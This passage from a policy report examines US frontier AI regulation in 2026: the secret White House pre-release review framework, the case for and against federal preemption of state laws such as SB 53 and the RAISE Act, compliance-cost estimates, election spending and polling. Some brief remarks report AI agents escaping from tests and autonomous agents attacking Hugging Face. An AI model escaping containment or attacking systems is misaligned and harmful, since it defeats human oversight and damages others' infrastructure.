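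A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. When governments license speech, courts have required clear standards and prompt review by a judge. The June letter came with no published standards. Even a successful lawsuit might come too late, since a model can lose much of its commercial value in the months before a ruling.

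In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and showed it to selected technology companies, according to Semafor, but did not publish it. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the text, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

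More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

In its reply of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had refused to release them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

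The list gives some idea of what the government is keeping secret, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft of an executive order from May. Officials may have other authority, but they have not publicly pointed to any.

#### What secrecy protects

Officials have real reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack worry the United States and which it can detect. It might also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of trusted partners would reveal to hackers which companies held a powerful tool before its public release. The government also says that it derived the list from confidential customer information submitted by AI companies, and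 that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

Companies may also share more information if they trust officials to keep it private. A developer that finds an unpatched flaw in widely used software should not have to announce it publicly before the software's maker can fix it. California accepts the same reasoning when it exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law.

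#### What it costs

These reasons justify hiding the benchmark more than hiding the procedure. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long a review may last and how a company can object. SB 53 offers a precedent, since it lets developers redact sensitive passages but requires them to explain what kind of information they removed and why.

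Without seeing the procedure, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats rival companies alike or whether its tests are any good. Officials might clear a dangerous model because their benchmark missed something, and the independent researchers best able to notice the gap would not know which abilities the government had tested.

Secrecy also favours established companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up may have to guess at rules that its largest competitors have read. The state frontier laws, by contrast, are public and reserve the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

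Congress and the states also lose information they need. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would be useful for only a few weeks, because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law on sharing cyber threat information. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit warned that White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance".

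State officials deciding whether to add their own pre-release tests, as California's governor has proposed, cannot find out what the federal tests cover. They might duplicate the federal tests or wrongly assume that those tests cover a risk. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the government may keep the framework secret.

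## The arguments for and against one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule argue that state AI laws duplicate work, hurt small companies and let one state govern the other 49. They add that state officials lack the secret information needed to judge national security risks, and that a patchwork of state laws helps China. Most of these arguments concern state AI law in general, and some apply poorly to the three frontier laws.

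### The case for uniformity

A company that sells one model in every state gains nothing by reporting the same incident to several offices on separate forms. Each extra filing adds a deadline the company could miss, and may take time from the engineers trying to contain the incident.

The frontier laws cause less duplication than this suggests. MultiState describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* predicted that New York's amendment would make it easier to comply in several states. In S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance work at the consultancy KPMG, says most large companies build one framework around recognised standards and do not tailor it to each state.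 KPMG has barely changed its own framework since 2023, although governments have proposed thousands of rules in that time. The remaining duplication is mostly separate registration, fees and incident reports.

The argument that differing state laws hurt small companies is weaker for frontier laws than for other kinds of AI law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called fragmentation "a manageable cost of doing business" for the technology giants and an insurmountable barrier for start-ups. That could be true of a 20-person firm selling hiring software in a dozen states, but the frontier laws apply to almost no start-ups. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under California's law.

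Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argued in comments reported by S&P Global that the RAISE Act would make it harder for start-ups to build products because it regulates the models underneath them. Compliance costs could lead model developers to raise prices or delay releases. The effect on start-ups depends on how large those costs are, and The App Association, another small-business group, conceded that the full economic impact of state AI laws "remains uncertain".

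In February 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, argued that one state was governing the others. They called New York a "de facto national regulator" and asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list of onerous laws. They had a point, since Texans cannot vote out New York's legislators and the largest developers apply one set of practices nationwide. But so far, the main effect on Texans is that they can read documents the companies might not otherwise have published. A limit on computing power, such as the one proposed in California's SB 27, could however deprive them of a product.

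Federal expertise is probably the best argument for a national role. CAISI can test a model in classified settings, while a state official who reads that a model gives "limited help" with a nerve agent has no way to check. When Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems, federal agencies were better able than any state to judge the danger. But this expertise supports federal testing more than it supports removing state disclosure laws, which do not require state officials to decide whether a model is safe. Federal testing and state disclosure laws both operated in 2026 without interfering with each other.

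The Fortune commentary also argues that American engineers waste their talent on contradictory state rules while Chinese companies follow one national framework, though it acknowledges that Beijing's rules are not light. A frontier developer's supply of chips, electricity and researchers probably matters far more to competition with China than filing a few reports. The state laws may help a little, because they require large developers to explain how they protect model weights from theft. A state limit on research would be much harder to defend against this argument.

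### What compliance costs

No company is known to have disclosed what it spends on complying with SB 53. The available figures are forecasts for other rules, and most are based on guesswork.

The closest estimate concerns an early version of the RAISE Act. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) article, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would create for one frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest first-year estimate equals about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

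These figures may be too high for the current law. The chatbots read a version of the bill that still required outside audits and banned unreasonably risky models. New York has since dropped both provisions, but Illinois has brought back the audit requirement, and nobody has published an estimate of its cost.

Even the highest estimate is small for a company of the size these laws target. At $1,000 an hour, about ten times the wage that economists working for California assumed for a lawyer, the first year would cost:

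2,810 × $1,000 = $2.81 million

That is 0.14 percent of the revenue of Stonebrook, the hypothetical developer that earns $2 billion a year. The same sum would be a serious expense for a start-up, which helps explain why legislators set the revenue threshold so high.

The method is weak because a chatbot's estimate isn't based on payroll records. Different models' estimates for the later years differed by a factor of almost six. Rinehart took the spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law's costs were, but it could equally mean that chatbots are bad at estimating them.

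The one official estimate for a similar rule comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed under President Biden that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. The bureau expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) notes that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the figure far too low. The head of a crypto payments company, which the rule would not have covered, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year.

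Rinehart asked three chatbots the same question and got answers of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Rinehart concludes that chatbots consistently predict higher costs than officials do, but one of the three answers was lower than the official figure. Official estimates are unreliable too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

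All these forecasts cover only the cost of paperwork. They leave out the safety tests themselves, which the largest developers were already running, and any sales lost if a company delays a model to finish its reports. They also leave out what New York will charge large developers to run its new office. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, these developers will split the office's costs proportionally, and each share could be noticeable because there are so few of them.

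Some industry groups use much larger figures. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. CCIA, a computer and communications trade group, claims that overriding state AI regulations would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra revenue. The Colorado figure is for an anti-discrimination law that covered ordinary businesses using AI, and the state replaced that law before it took effect. For its estimate, CCIA assumes that state rules hold back the use of AI across the whole economy. Neither figure measures what it costs a handful of developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

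### Why a thousand bills is the wrong measure

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of state AI bills. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported that states passed 150 in 2025 and were considering more than 1,500 in 2026. These figures are accurate enough, but they depend on what counts as an AI bill, and few of the bills affect frontier developers.

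Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the figure of 1,000 bills that supporters of the 2025 moratorium used. In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025), Adler found that about 40 percent were not really about AI. About 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirement on developers, and roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. Applied one after another, those proportions shrink the total quickly:

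- 1,000 bills in the original count
- 600 that really concern AI
- 60 that place specific requirements on AI developers
- 12 that become law, if these bills pass as often as others

Adler thought that no more than about 40 proposals a year would matter to frontier development. On the other side of the debate, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, similarly said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Many of the others set up task forces or allocate money. The Institute for Family Studies' review of 276 enacted bills includes laws under which states invest in the AI industry.

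The count reflects some real burdens. Lawyers have to read bills that later fail, and a frontier developer that also runs a chatbot must obey state laws on chatbots, privacy and deepfakes. But removing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would leave those other laws in place. Critics could show more convincingly that the frontier laws are a burden by naming two duties that conflict, as Adler asked them to do.

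### The case for state action

Three states adopted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress adopted none. If Congress had blocked such state laws in July 2025, developers would have had no legal duty to publish a safety framework when their agents began escaping from tests a year later.

States have also tried different approaches. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 appears in none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, but a Michigan bill would follow Illinois in requiring audits. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act took its main thresholds from California.

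States are an imperfect laboratory for frontier AI laws because companies apply the same safety practices in states with and without one, which leaves no comparison group. No one will be able to show that SB 53 made Californians safer than Texans. But states can learn whether a law is workable, including whether companies meet a 72-hour deadline, whether enough auditors exist, and which incidents a definition misses. Congress can now check its own definition of an incident against a real case, the attack on Hugging Face.

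#### Does disclosure become paperwork?

Rinehart objects that laws like the RAISE Act reward compliance more than safety, and calls the result "regulatory theater". A company can pay someone to write an impressive framework and change nothing in its laboratories. McGowan similarly said of AI governance in general that writing a programme is fairly easy, but that it is "much more difficult to test and validate" whether the systems work. KPMG has found AI products whose safeguards did not work as intended.

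The first year of SB 53 gives this objection some support. OpenAI promised risk tiers for its new models, then made three major releases without them. But outsiders noticed only because the promise was public. Audits should make it harder for companies to break such promises, though an auditor who only checks documents could just add more paperwork.

Rinehart also thinks the RAISE Act regulates the wrong thing. To build a biological weapon, a criminal needs dangerous materials as well as advice, and developers increasingly stop misuse with filters and monitoring outside the model. This is a fair criticism of a law that tries to make the model itself safe, but it applies less to the current frontier laws, which let a company describe its filters and monitoring in its framework. Controls on materials also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since no criminal was directing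 them.

#### Can the states understand what they receive?

Suppose a developer sends a state office a summary claiming that its model cannot help with a pathogen. To judge that claim, the office would need a biologist and perhaps intelligence about what foreign laboratories have tried. Neither New York's office nor California's has the access to classified tests that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has.

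States can hire specialists or pay universities for advice, but they can't easily get secret information unless the federal government shares it. They currently can't even read the White House's framework for testing models before release. The federal government therefore has better experts, while the laws requiring companies to disclose information are state laws. Congress could combine the two without preempting state laws by having CAISI brief state officials.

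### Who wants what

The White House wants Congress to override state rules on model development and impose few federal duties. CSIS traces this policy to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. The plan also called for better testing of frontier models, which is also a goal of several state bills.

The free-market think tank R Street wants Congress to preempt state laws, though it opposed the FTC's attempt to do so. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes for light regulation that "addresses core concerns" and notes that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million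 to a political network that wants one national rulebook.

#### Backing a state law and a federal one

Anthropic supported SB 53 while saying that it would prefer federal rules. OpenAI supported the Illinois law as a step towards a national standard. Neither position has to be a contradiction. Suppose Stonebrook already tests its models carefully. It might rank the possible outcomes like this:

1. One federal law requires every large developer to do the same tests.
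2. Several state laws require them.
3. No law requires them, and rivals save money by skipping them.

A company that prefers a strong federal law to state laws, and state laws to no duties at all, should support state laws until Congress passes an equally strong federal law to replace them. It should oppose preemption without federal duties, because that would remove the state laws and put nothing in their place. A company's position on a weak federal bill is therefore useful evidence of whether it holds these preferences.

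Anthropic's public record fits the ranking fairly well. CSIS notes that the company offered legislators a model transparency law suitable for any level of government. Unlike the state laws, it included no security measures to protect model weights, which CSIS found surprising. Citation Needed's *Public First*, which tracks the political spending of a network supported by Anthropic, reports that critics suspect the company's preferred policies would also benefit its business. That could well be true, because a company spends less than its rivals to comply with a rule that matches its existing practices.

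OpenAI's position is less clear. It lobbied against SB 53 before it endorsed the Illinois law, and its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to the network that Andreessen and Horowitz fund. Brockman's donations are personal, but they support candidates who would probably accept a federal rule weaker than the Illinois law.

Meta, which also lobbied against SB 53, has concentrated on state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, listed Meta committees for state races in Texas and Illinois that had spent $1.9 million by June. Two more held $65 million unspent, $20 million of it in a California committee. The scale of this funding suggests that Meta does not expect Congress to end state regulation soon.

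#### Officials and advocates

Party does not reliably predict state officials' positions. The Democratic governors of California, New York and Illinois signed frontier laws, while the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed preemption. The 40 attorneys general who wrote to Congress against the moratorium came from both parties. In Illinois, Republicans helped pass the frontier law almost unanimously despite Trump's threats. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent", in a report carried by Fortune (2026). The Consumer Federation of America counted 219 AI bills signed into law, 62 percent of them in states that Trump won in 2024.

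The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has fought every federal preemption effort since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can displace state law, but this argument would not stop Congress from doing so. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, objects to the Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress. It said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would also sacrifice laws on child safety and civil rights. The draft left generally applicable laws alone, so its effect on child safety and civil rights laws would depend on how broadly courts read it.

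### Campaign money in 2026

Both sides took the dispute into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The $250 million figure in headlines includes about $170 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

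Leading the Future, the network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state law. The network said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks federal filings, lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent in 50 races. Some of the difference may be money raised by an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

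Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The network's super PACs had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by late October. Anthropic gave the parent organisation at least $20 million on condition that the money not go to elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs.

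The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, as a state legislator and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The two networks spent $21.3 million on him alone. The table adds results from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
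| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost to Don Davis |
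| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Marques won the primary but lost to Shomari Figures |

Leading the Future defeated Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain a vote for weak regulation. Evans, who had called New York a de facto national regulator, lost his seat. His loss is hard to attribute to Public First's $600,000, since Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans backed by either network lost.

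The election results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that by August a library of political advertising had collected more than 175 ads paid for by AI super PACs, most of which did not discuss AI. Where AI did matter to voters, data centres seem to have been the main issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to them helped shape important races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

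We could not have learned much from high win rates either. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Much of the rest of Leading the Future's autumn money went to candidates in safe seats, who were going to win anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

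### What voters told pollsters

Polls that ask about blocking the states find strong opposition. In June 2025 YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed legislation that "would block states from regulating AI for ten years". The Institute for Family Studies published the result in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey 2025). In November 2025 the institute asked about adding preemption to the defence bill, and 57 percent opposed it while 19 percent supported it. *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, the institute's summary, claims that majorities across parties were opposed, but only 43 percent of Trump voters were.

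Polls on a national standard show strong support for one. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters that same month, and 69 percent thought a single standard was important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies".

The two results are compatible, because a voter can want one good national law and still object to Congress blocking state laws before it has passed one. The wording of the questions also pushed people in opposite directions, since "block" sounds hostile and few people dislike start-ups. TechNet's question included a reason to say yes but no drawbacks.

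A poll by Napolitan News (2026) tested the argument about China by asking 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 which was the bigger risk. Of these, 43 percent chose letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation", 33 percent chose strict regulations that might help a country such as China take the lead, and 23 percent were unsure. Regulation had a modest lead even though the question included quite a strong case against it.

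None of these questions described the choice Congress faces under the FRONTIER Act, which is whether to replace some state duties with federal ones of similar or greater strength.

### Floors, ceilings and expiry dates

A federal floor is the safest choice for the public, because no existing duty disappears. Congress could require incident reports within 72 hours and let any state demand them sooner. Companies would still have to watch 50 legislatures, but Congress could remove most of the duplicate filing by creating one federal form. California and New York could already accept that form under their federal-equivalence clauses. The main drawback is that Trump would probably veto a floor, because it adds regulation without the preemption the White House wants.

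A federal ceiling with strong duties gives companies the single rulebook they ask for, and its audits could protect the public better than the present state laws. But this works only if the federal rule stays up to date. If Congress had made SB 53's list of critical safety incidents the national ceiling in 2025, no state could have added near misses to it after the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could give a federal agency the power to update the rule, but the agency's head would answer to a president who might prefer not to update it. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law would at least protect against a president who ignored violations.

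Time-limited preemption forces Congress to review it later. But three years is a long time in this field. Three years before December 2026, Senator Scott Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047, and no state had a frontier law. A pause would also make it harder for states to resume regulating. New York's new office would lose most of its frontier work and its specialists would leave, so the state would have to rebuild the office when the law took effect again.

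The arguments for uniformity support some kinds of preemption better than others. Duplication is a good reason for one incident form and one deadline. The concern that one state would govern the rest is a good reason for Congress to decide whether anyone should limit computing power. Neither is a good reason to stop a state from requiring a company to publish more about its tests, since publishing more costs little and benefits people everywhere.

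Whichever design Congress chooses, it could avoid the gap in both House proposals by starting preemption only when the federal duties begin. Companies would then have to make state filings for about one more year. This would take each company 1,600 hours of work, based on Rinehart's highest estimate for any year of compliance after the first.
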